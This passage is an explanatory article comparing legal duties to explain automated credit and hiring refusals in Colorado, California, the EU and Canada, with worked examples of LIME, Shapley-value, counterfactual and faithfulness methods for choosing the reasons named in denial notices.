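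The draft gives companies more freedom to withhold trade secrets than the Court of Justice does. An organization must tell the person that it has withheld a secret, but it doesn't have to submit the material to a court or regulator first.

### Who gets Colorado's reasons

A lender that already sends an adverse action notice under US credit law doesn't have to write separate reasons for Colorado. Under the August draft, it must send that notice within thirty days and add instructions for requesting more information, correcting data and asking for human review. Regulation B therefore still determines which reasons a refused borrower sees.

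The exemption could leave some job applicants without any reasons for their rejection. In one of the draft's examples, an employer's system uses consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 candidates for interview, and the employer sends the other 77 the notice that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. The notice identifies the company that supplied the report and explains how to dispute it, but it doesn't have to give the employer's reasons. An employer that used no consumer report would have to state its principal reasons.

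The Department revised the draft twice, so the August wording may differ from what finally applies. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gave September 23 as the deadline for a new version, which came out on October 6. Businesses and consumer groups both objected to the draft. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, opposed a rule entitling people to see their scores and rankings on request. The Chamber feared that they could use a score to reverse-engineer the model. It also objected to naming every source of data, including each data broker, and wanted to disclose only categories such as "public records". The source's name matters to someone with a namesake's court record on her file because it tells her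 where to get the error corrected. The privacy organization EPIC told the Department that many of the draft rules would let organizations keep avoiding responsibility.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarizes the comment that the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed on the October draft. She objects that "employment information" doesn't tell a rejected applicant what to investigate. An applicant told that the employer had four months of relevant experience on record and required twelve could dispute the record, the way the employer applied its requirement, or the conclusion it drew. Thornhill also wants notices to separate the factors that produced the system's output from the employer's reasons for acting on it, which top-factor explanations normally leave out.

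The Attorney General adopted the rules on November 19, 2026. According to the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), they presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the process. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding had the time, authority and expertise to review other substantial information, and did so. The Chamber had objected to a similar presumption in the October draft, arguing that a reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the system on independent grounds. That is true, but outsiders can't see what a reviewer was thinking, and without some presumption an employer could avoid the notice just by saying the score made no difference.

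Staney reports that the 30-day deadline for the disclosure remains and that an employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If a candidate asks for a human review, the employer has 45 days to finish it. On December 3 the rules were adopted but not yet final. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

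### California and Canada

California's requirements for automated decisions also start on January 1, 2027. They are part of a larger set of privacy regulations that took effect a year earlier, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. They apply only to businesses that exceed certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households a year.

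California's test for what counts as an automated decision is much narrower than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a system must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company whose recruiter meets all three conditions falls outside California's rules, while in Colorado the same arrangement would only help the company rebut a presumption.

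California requires businesses to provide much of the information before the decision, including that they will use such a system, what kinds of personal information affect the output, and how to opt out. Afterward, a person can ask what the system was for, how it processed her information, what output it produced and how the business used it. Zweifel-Keegan describes this as including the "parameters". A business that took that word literally and sent a table of model weights would repeat the mistake that the Court of Justice identified, and would probably also breach California's general rule that privacy disclosures use plain language. California does not require businesses to send a letter with the principal reasons automatically, so a person who is refused has to know that she can ask. In many cases the business must also let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

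The 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds only federal departments, requires individual explanations of refusals to be in plain language. Each explanation must cover the system's role, the data and their sources, the criteria the department applied, the output and how to interpret it, and a justification of the decision that includes the principal factors. The department must also mention any way to challenge the decision. The directive lists the output and the justification separately, which is close to what Thornhill asked Colorado for. Departments must also check that the data going into a system are accurate, but this doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful.

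### One rejection under six rules

Suppose a private employer's system gives a job applicant a low score, and a recruiter reads her file, agrees with the score and rejects her. Regulation B doesn't apply because this isn't a credit decision, and the Canadian directive doesn't apply because the employer is private. In California, she has no right to an explanation if the recruiter's review was genuine. Under the GDPR, her right depends on how heavily the recruiter relied on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act would cover her once the Act's high-risk rules apply, provided that she asks for an explanation and considers the decision harmful to her fundamental rights. In Colorado, the employer has to send her a notice without being asked, unless it can prove that the score didn't influence the outcome.

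| Rule | Trigger | Content | Accuracy duty | Language duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US credit) | Lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, with or without a model | Specific principal reasons | Reasons must accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored | Clear and conspicuous |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects; person asks | Which personal data the organization used, and how | Must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" | Concise and intelligible; clear and plain language |
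| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk system's output; person asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | "Clear and meaningful" |
| Colorado (August 2026 draft rules) | Output materially influences an adverse outcome | Principal reasons, with any inferences, scores and automatic-denial factors behind them, within 30 days | Reasons must be accurate; being unable to explain them is a violation | Plain language without jargon; 12-point type in posted notices |
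| California | System substantially replaces human decision-making; person asks | The system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it | None stated | Plain, straightforward language |
| Canada's directive (2023 version) | Federal department refuses a client using a system above the lowest impact level | The system's role, data, criteria and output, and the principal factors in the decision | Covers the input data, not the explanation | Plain language |

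## How the top factors are computed

None of the rules above specifies how to find the factors that counted most. The usual methods all change part of a person's file, run the model again and measure how far the score moves. They differ in which changes they try and in how they reduce the results to one number per feature.

Shanklin and colleagues invented an applicant to show how a notice can omit the entry most worth checking. Her case is simple enough to work through with every method. Her lender's model predicts default, so a higher score is worse. The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default, so 0 means a 50 percent risk. The table compares her with a reference applicant whom the lender approved. The feature values are illustrative.

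| Feature | Applicant | Reference | Effect on the log-odds of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 2 years | 15 years | +4 together with high card use, otherwise nothing |
| Card use (share of limit) | 90% | 20% | +4 together with short history, otherwise nothing |
| Late payments | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 5 | 0 | +2.5 |

Suppose the reference has log-odds of −7.5, a default risk of about 0.06 percent, and the applicant has log-odds of 2, a risk of 88 percent. The gap between them is 9.5. Few real gaps are this wide, but the round numbers make the arithmetic easy. The lender's notice has room for two reasons.

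### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. In each copy, a random selection of features is "off" and the rest keep their original values.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
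3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original case and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Choose a small number of features and fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the score from which of them are on. The coefficients are the attributions.

LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*). *L* measures how poorly *g* matches the real model *f* on the copies, weighted by *π*, and Ω penalizes complexity, which here means using too many features.

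The original examples for LIME were texts and images, where turning a feature off means deleting a word or graying out a patch. In one, a classifier sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". A developer can discover a flaw like that from a few rough explanations, but a denial notice has to be right about each applicant.

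A lender can't delete an applicant's income or credit history, so turning a feature "off" has to mean replacing its value with another, such as the reference's. Four features give sixteen on/off combinations, few enough to include every one. If *D* is the straight-line distance between on/off patterns, each feature turned off multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor *w*. Credit history matters only in copies where card use is on, and those make up 1/(1 + *w*) of the total weight, so the coefficient for credit history is 4/(1 + *w*). Card use gets the same coefficient.

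| Weight factor *w* | Credit history | Card use | Late payments | Inquiries | Reasons in a two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all sixteen combinations count equally) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Late payments, inquiries |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3 | 2.5 | Late payments, then a tie between history and card use |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3 | 2.5 | Credit history, card use |
| Close to 0 (only the applicant and the four single changes count) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Credit history, card use |

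The list reverses when the width *σ* changes, even though the model, the applicant and the reference are the same in every row. Nothing in credit law or in the model determines the right width. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME's choice of weights as heuristic.

Neither extreme describes the model well. The regression with equal weights is off by exactly 1 on all sixteen combinations. The regression on the applicant and the four single changes matches those five scores exactly, but its coefficients add up to 13.5, so it scores the reference at −11.5 instead of −7.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is far from linear even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the regression fits and telling the user. A lender could at least keep that figure on file for an examiner.

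### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) builds on a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the formula with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share of the profit is a weighted average of the amounts they add when they join each possible group of colleagues. In a credit model, the features correspond to the employees and the score corresponds to the profit.

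Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the features in the set *S* are on. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random order. The second is what *i* adds when the features in *S* are already on. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore gives an equivalent method, which switches the features on one at a time in random order and averages what each one adds across orders.

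Four features can be turned on in 24 orders. Credit history adds 4 if card use is already on and nothing otherwise. Card use comes before credit history in half of the orders, so credit history adds 2 on average, and card use gets 2 by the same reasoning. The formula gives the same result because the four sets that include card use have weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to one half. Late payments add 3 in every order and inquiries add 2.5.

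The Shapley values are 2 for credit history, 2 for card use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. The notice therefore lists late payments and inquiries, although changing either credit history or card use alone would lower the score by the full 4.

Shapley values are popular mainly because no other way of dividing *v* has all four of these properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's.
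- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes *v* gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two features with interchangeable effects on *v* get equal attributions.
- **Linearity:** if a score is the sum of two models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee prove uniqueness from a slightly different set of properties that includes consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its attribution can't fall. Older methods lack this property. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small models of disease risk. An earlier method for decision trees gave a cough a lower attribution in the model where it had more influence.

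The axioms also explain the odd list of reasons. Under efficiency, history and card use can't each get 4, because the total would be 13.5 and the gap is only 9.5. Symmetry requires them to share the 4 equally, so each gets 2. Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people find such a split natural. They told 34 online participants that a fever and a cough together had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This supports using the Shapley value to divide a total, but the researchers didn't ask which symptom the patient should hear about or treat.

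The ranking makes sense for a denial notice if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the score gap. Shanklin and colleagues point out that US credit rules don't require that reading.

### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation takes one run of the model for every combination of features: 16 runs for four features, about a million for twenty, and an impossible number for a hundred. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets around this with a regression like LIME's, but on combinations drawn at random and with weights that lead to the Shapley values. With *M* features, a combination that has *k* of them on gets the weight

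(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*) ]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *M*. In the example, combinations with one or three features on have a weight of 1/4, and those with two on have 1/8. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the regression has to match the applicant's and the reference's scores exactly. LIME's weights, by contrast, always fall with distance from the applicant, which makes the reference count least.

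The LIME-style regression with equal weights also gave 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, but only because no effect in the example involves more than two features. If a penalty of 4 required three features at once, each would have a Shapley value of 1.33, but the regression would give each 1.

### What it means to remove a feature

The axioms determine how to divide *v* but not *v* itself, which depends on the values that replace the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this makes the uniqueness result much weaker than it sounds, because many different calculations qualify as *the* Shapley value.

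The example uses baseline Shapley, which takes all replacement values from one reference record. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary the choice of record can be, using a model that includes gender and a reference record with a zero for every feature. If men are coded as 0, being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction. If men are coded as 1, it contributes −10 to the same man's prediction, although the models are equivalent.

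Two references with equal scores can lead to different reasons. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who also has only two years of credit history but is otherwise identical to the original reference. This person's log-odds are still −7.5, because a short history has no effect unless card use is high. Because the applicant and the new reference have equally short histories, the full 4 is attributed to card use, and the notice lists card use and late payments.

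Lenders can also average over many references. Interventional Shapley values, also known as marginal ones, take the missing values from a set of reference records, ignoring the values that are on. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, a 2021 paper, proves that this equals the average of the baseline Shapley values computed against each record. Conditional Shapley values instead take the missing values from people who resemble the applicant in the features that are on. If an applicant has three late payments, and late payments are on while card use is off, the method fills in card use typical of people with three late payments.

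*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the interventional and conditional versions agree if all features are independent. But many features in credit data are correlated. Suppose a model adds 2 to the log-odds for high card use and ignores the number of cards. Half of all applicants have many cards and high use, and the other half have neither. An applicant with both has log-odds 1 above the average. The interventional version attributes this whole difference to card use. The conditional version attributes 0.5 to card use and 0.5 to the number of cards, because knowing that an applicant has many cards is enough to tell that her use is high.

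Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten available features, where conditional Shapley values gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Computing these values also requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this dependence as typically unknown. If a method only looks up people in the data who share the applicant's exact values, and nobody shares any of them, every feature gets the same attribution.

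The weakness of the interventional version is that it runs the model on people who couldn't exist. For example, an applicant who owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit has a card use of 90 percent. If the method replaces only her card use, the model might receive the same debt and limit with a card use of 20 percent. The training data may contain no record like that, so the prediction may be unreliable. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids this particular problem by replacing balance, limit and card use together.

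For a denial notice, the interventional version or baseline Shapley is still the better choice. A US lender may list only factors that its system scored, and the conditional version can list a factor that the system ignored.

SHAP values can be conditional or interventional, so a lender that reports only that it used "SHAP" hasn't told an examiner which kind it computed. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but they simplified the computation by assuming that features are independent, which produces interventional values.

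### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues, is a fast method for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Instead of running the model once per combination of features, it sends all combinations down a tree together and tracks what proportion reaches each endpoint. Because Shapley values are linear, it can then add up the results for the separate trees. For a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features, it took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction.

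When a tree splits on a missing feature, the original version follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes this as an imperfect attempt to estimate conditional values. The weights depend on how the tree is arranged as well as on what it predicts. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which two trees make identical predictions, but the same feature has a positive attribution in one and a negative attribution in the other. A lender could therefore rearrange its trees so that a reason for refusal becomes a point in the applicant's favor, without changing any decisions.

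TreeSHAP also has an interventional version, which was the software's default by 2023. Its results depend only on the model's predictions and the chosen reference records, so rearranging the trees without changing the predictions does not change the results.

### From numbers to a notice

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo set out a full procedure for denial notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The lender groups related features into reasons that an applicant can understand, chooses an approved reference, and uses baseline Shapley to divide the score gap between applicant and reference among the groups. It then ranks the groups and names the top few. The researchers rejected LIME for this purpose because a line fitted near the applicant may describe the model badly at a distant reference. In the example,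 the regression on single changes missed the reference's score by 4.

One demonstration of feature grouping used simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features and a neural network that estimated the risk of default. The lender refused anyone with a risk above 25 percent. One refused applicant had a risk of 85.8 percent. Without grouping, her four largest attributions were 1.85 for accounts past due in the last year, 1.71 for the amount past due, 1.57 for length of credit history and 0.98 for accounts past due in the last six months. A notice listing those four reasons would have told her about late payments three times. With grouping, the attributions were 4.48 for late payments and 1.79 for credit history, and no other group raised her risk.

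The three late-payment features totaled 4.55 before grouping, slightly more than the group's 4.48. The values differ because a group enters each ordering as a single unit. Suppose three features add 6 when all are on and nothing otherwise. Each has a Shapley value of 2. If the lender groups two of them, the group and the remaining feature count equally and get 3 each, although the two grouped features totaled 4 before. The totals agree if no effect involves more than two features. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that lenders therefore can't generally add up TreeSHAP's results for individual features to get a group's value. They have to switch whole groups on and off and run the calculation again. In the Wells Fargo case the discrepancy was too small to affect the order, but it could change the order when factors are close.

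In the worked example, a lender that counted credit history and card use as one factor would name that factor first, with 4, but the applicant wouldn't know which part to check. Sudjianto and Burakov raise the same problem with a group for card debt, where a large attribution doesn't show whether the trouble was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use.

The scale of the score can also change which factors the notice names. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale, but they say the method also works with probabilities. In the worked example, the Shapley values in probability are about 25 percentage points each for credit history and card use, 21 for late payments and 18 for inquiries, so the notice would now name history and card use. This happens because the reference's risk is so close to zero that the first features to enter hardly change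 the probability, and each feature's average therefore depends mostly on what it adds late in the order. History adds 76 points when it enters last, and late payments add 61.

For the reference, Nair and colleagues list several options:

- the best or nearly best value of every feature
- a percentile of each feature, such as the median
- the closest point at which the lender would have approved this applicant
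- the closest such point that she can reach by changing only certain features

Their demonstration used the 75th percentile of every feature as the reference, which had a default risk of 1.6 percent, far below the 25 percent cutoff. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the cutoff, because the record of someone who barely qualified is better evidence of what was required than an excellent record. One of the two methods in the official comments on US credit law also uses a reference near the cutoff.

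Even when refused applicants are compared only with people who just passed, the main reason for refusal can depend on which of those people are chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated refused applicants and compared each one with 50 such people, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. The main reason differed between the two methods for 32 percent of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula for default risk changed the main reason for only about 7 percent, so in this simulation the choice of reference group mattered more than the model's errors.

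In the most extreme case they found, an applicant with a seriously overdue account was using 53 percent of her card limit. Compared with a random selection of people who had just passed, her late payments contributed 1.87 and her card debt −0.07. Compared with the similar applicants, who had all paid late too but used only 27 percent of their limits on average, her card debt contributed 1.14 and her late payments 0.61. Both lists are correct for their comparison group.

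Some odd reasons come from the model itself. Nair and colleagues constrained their neural network so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. Without such constraints, even a perfectly accurate explanation might list a good payment record as a reason for refusal. Nair and colleagues argue that lenders should fix this problem in the model, since no explanation method can make such a reason sensible.

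### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, which Günther and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, don't divide up a score. To find one, a lender searches for the smallest change to the applicant's file that would have led to approval:

minimize distance(*x*, *x*′) subject to *p*(*x*′) ≤ *t*

Here *x* is the applicant's file, *x*′ the altered file, *p* the predicted risk of default and *t* the highest risk the lender accepts. Suppose *t* is 20 percent in the worked example.

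| Features changed to the reference's values | Log-odds | Risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 88% | Refuse |
| Credit history | −2 | 12% | Approve |
| Card use | −2 | 12% | Approve |
| Late payments | −1 | 27% | Refuse |
| Inquiries | −0.5 | 38% | Refuse |
| Late payments and inquiries | −3.5 | 3% | Approve |

She would have been approved if she had changed either of the features that the Shapley notice left out, whereas she would have had to change both of the features it named. This result depends on the lender's cutoff, which is not used to compute the Shapley values. If the lender accepted a risk of 30 percent, having no late payments would also have been enough.

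The smallest change depends on how the lender measures distance, because thirteen years of credit history and 70 percentage points of card use have no common unit. A lender that wants to give useful advice would choose card use, since the applicant can pay down her cards but can't speed up her credit history. It could tell her that it would have approved her if she had been using 20 percent of her limit instead of 90 percent. A smaller reduction might also have been enough, and the lender could check by running the model on the values in between.

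One of Nair and colleagues' options for the reference combines counterfactuals with attributions by using the closest point at which the lender would have approved the applicant. If that point is her own file with lower card use, card use gets a Shapley value of 4 and every other factor gets 0. The notice would give a single, useful reason, but it would leave out her three late payments. Nair and colleagues mention two other drawbacks, that the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate from limited data and that a lender may find it hard to explain to customers why each has a different reference.

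A counterfactual guarantees approval only for the exact values it states. Günther and colleagues propose that lenders calculate how far the other values can vary before the advice fails, and print the result on an "explanation card". Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to save 100 marks. The card also says that any larger amount would work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that changing jobs could alter the decision.

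## Mathematical results on what attributions can show

SHAP, LIME and a search for counterfactuals can give different reasons for the same refusal. One way to choose between them is to measure which reasons are most faithful to the model. Researchers have proposed many such measures, but these can also give conflicting results.

### Three measures of faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues compare three of them. In each, *s* is the model's score in favor of the outcome being explained, which here is refusal, so a higher score means a stronger case for refusal. Removing a feature means replacing the applicant's value with the reference's.

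Infidelity treats the attributions as predictions. The tester subtracts an amount *I*, drawn from some chosen distribution of changes, from the applicant's file *x*. The attributions *φ* predict how far the score will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error:

infidelity = average of [ *φ* · *I* − ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ignore the numbers and test only the short list of named features, *R*:

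sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the named features alone should support the refusal almost as strongly as the whole file does, and high comprehensiveness, because removing those features should greatly weaken the case for refusal. Lower infidelity is also better.

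Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features, A to D. The applicant has all four and scores 20. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. With only two features present, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D.

| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Two reasons named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
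|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The first row scores best on infidelity, computed here from single-feature changes, because its attributions match the four drops exactly. But A and B do almost nothing without C and D, so the same explanation scores worst on sufficiency. The model isn't strange, since adding a feature never lowers the score. The example proves that the measures can conflict, but it can't show how often they do.

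### What the explanation claims

The conflict might arise because researchers mean different things by faithfulness, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that faithfulness is a single requirement, accuracy about the model's behavior, but that this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. A notice that names C and D could mean that the refusal depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The comprehensiveness metric tests the first claim, and the sufficiency metric tests the second.

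They support this by rewriting eight published measures in a common form, where the measures differ only in which altered files to try, what result counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. The argument is persuasive for notices, but some of the agreement comes from the selection, because the form allows only measures based on the model's scores on altered files. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject all eight.

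They then apply this to the Shapley procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed for denial notices. They prove that picking the *k* factors with the largest Shapley values is the same as picking the notice *N* with the highest value of

correlation between *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *D* removed) and the share of *N*'s factors that are in *D*

where *D* is a group of factors drawn at random with KernelSHAP's weights. A notice does well if removing more of its factors tends to go with a larger fall in the score. For the applicant whose short credit history and heavy card use count only together, a notice naming late payments and inquiries gets 0.69, and one naming history and card use gets 0.43. A measure based on correcting one factor at a time would reverse that order.

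Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the form of a notice, the credit rules or the purposes of the law justify these choices. They find good reasons to use a reference near the cutoff, but none that settles how to treat joint effects. A good result on a faithfulness measure can't settle that either, because the measure is already built on one way of treating them.

### Predicting the effect of a change

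An applicant who reads "income too low" will probably conclude that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that attributions often can't support this conclusion. Its theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score gap, which is the efficiency property of Shapley values. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for neural networks.

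Suppose income is the only feature, and two models estimate the probability of repayment as follows.

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $55,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| $90,000 (reference) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Completeness requires the income attribution to be 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30 in both models. Yet a $5,000 raise would help the applicant under Model 1 and hurt her under Model 2.

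The general theorem concerns anyone who uses an attribution to decide which of two behaviors a model has near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognizing the first behavior, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognizing the second. Both are worst cases over all models that behave that way. Whatever rule the person follows,

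specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof extends the income example by leaving a model unchanged near the applicant and changing it farther away until the attribution takes any desired value.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the reference data include values outside the range of interest. It also assumes a class of models flexible enough to allow this bending, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, because in them a feature has the same effect everywhere.

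Bilodeau and colleagues find a similar problem on average, not just for the worst model in a huge class, even in the very simple family *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*. With *n* = 2, an applicant at *x* = 1, and a reference group split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the slope at the applicant is 2*a* − 1 and the attribution is 0.36*a* − 1. For any *a* between 0.5 and about 2.78, the attribution is negative although the score rises with *x* at *x* = 1. If *a* follows a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31 percent of the time.

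Their own remedy is to run the model on altered files. Suppose the score can change by at most *L* per unit of the feature, and the tester tries *n* random values within a distance *δ* of the applicant's. The test never reports an effect where there is none, and it detects an effect of size *ε* with probability

1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs detect it 92 percent of the time. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 runs. A lender can easily do that many, but an applicant who has only the letter can't run the model. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to relying on the letter than to the lender's ability to find out.

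### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

A notice can also name a factor that made no difference to the result. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define this precisely. A set of features is sufficient if fixing the applicant's values for them guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, *S* is sufficient for the prediction *f*(*x*) if

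*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every file *x*′ that matches *x* on *S*

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a very small model in which the Shapley values are the wrong way round.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
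|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes (the case to explain) | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

A "yes" on feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 when feature 1 is fixed, 1.25 when feature 2 is fixed, and 1 when both are. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and −0.25 if it is fixed second, which average to a Shapley value of 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and 0 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

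The arithmetic is correct, because learning that feature 2 is "yes" does raise the expected output. Whether feature 2 is irrelevant depends on what counts as the same result. The example works if the result is the exact score. But if a lender refuses everyone with an output above 0, "yes" on feature 2 also guarantees refusal by itself, because 1 and 1.5 are both above 0. The example doesn't work for this decision because both features are relevant to it.

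Yes-or-no predictions can have the same problem. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions that take four yes-or-no features and don't always give the same answer. In 61.72 percent of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger Shapley value, ignoring sign, than a relevant one. In 11.9 percent, a relevant feature had a value of zero, the reverse error noted in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the misranking result to functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

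The 61.72 percent figure overstates the danger for denial notices. It counts every function with an error on at least one of its sixteen inputs, but only about 10 percent of all inputs had an error. A denial notice also lists only factors that counted against the applicant, so the error matters most when the irrelevant and relevant features push in the same direction. That happened in 11.65 percent of functions and about 1 percent of inputs. These figures weight all functions and inputs equally, but a model fitted to repayment records is not a random function.

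The main reply keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function *v*, which assigns a value to each set of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the errors entirely to the usual choice of *v*, the expected output. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead gives importance to features that turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In the simplest version, *v*(*S*) is 1 if *S* is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 in the small model then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

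This would also change the notice for the applicant with the short credit history. If the lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 20 percent, and each factor can take only her value or the reference's, history and card use get 5/12 each, while late payments and inquiries get 1/12 each. The lender would then name history and card use, which the ordinary Shapley ranking left out.

The new values add up to 1, so they no longer divide up the score gap. The lender must also prove that a set of features is sufficient whatever values the remaining features take, which can take enormous computation for a large model. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge this as a drawback of logic-based explanations.

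### Advice that jumps between similar applicants

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that giving useful advice can conflict with giving two people with nearly identical files the nearly identical explanations they might expect.

They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions always point toward a change that works. If the applicant can move up to a distance *δ*, and some file *y* within that distance would improve her result enough, then

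*φ*(*x*) = *α*(*y* − *x*) for some such *y* and some *α* > 0

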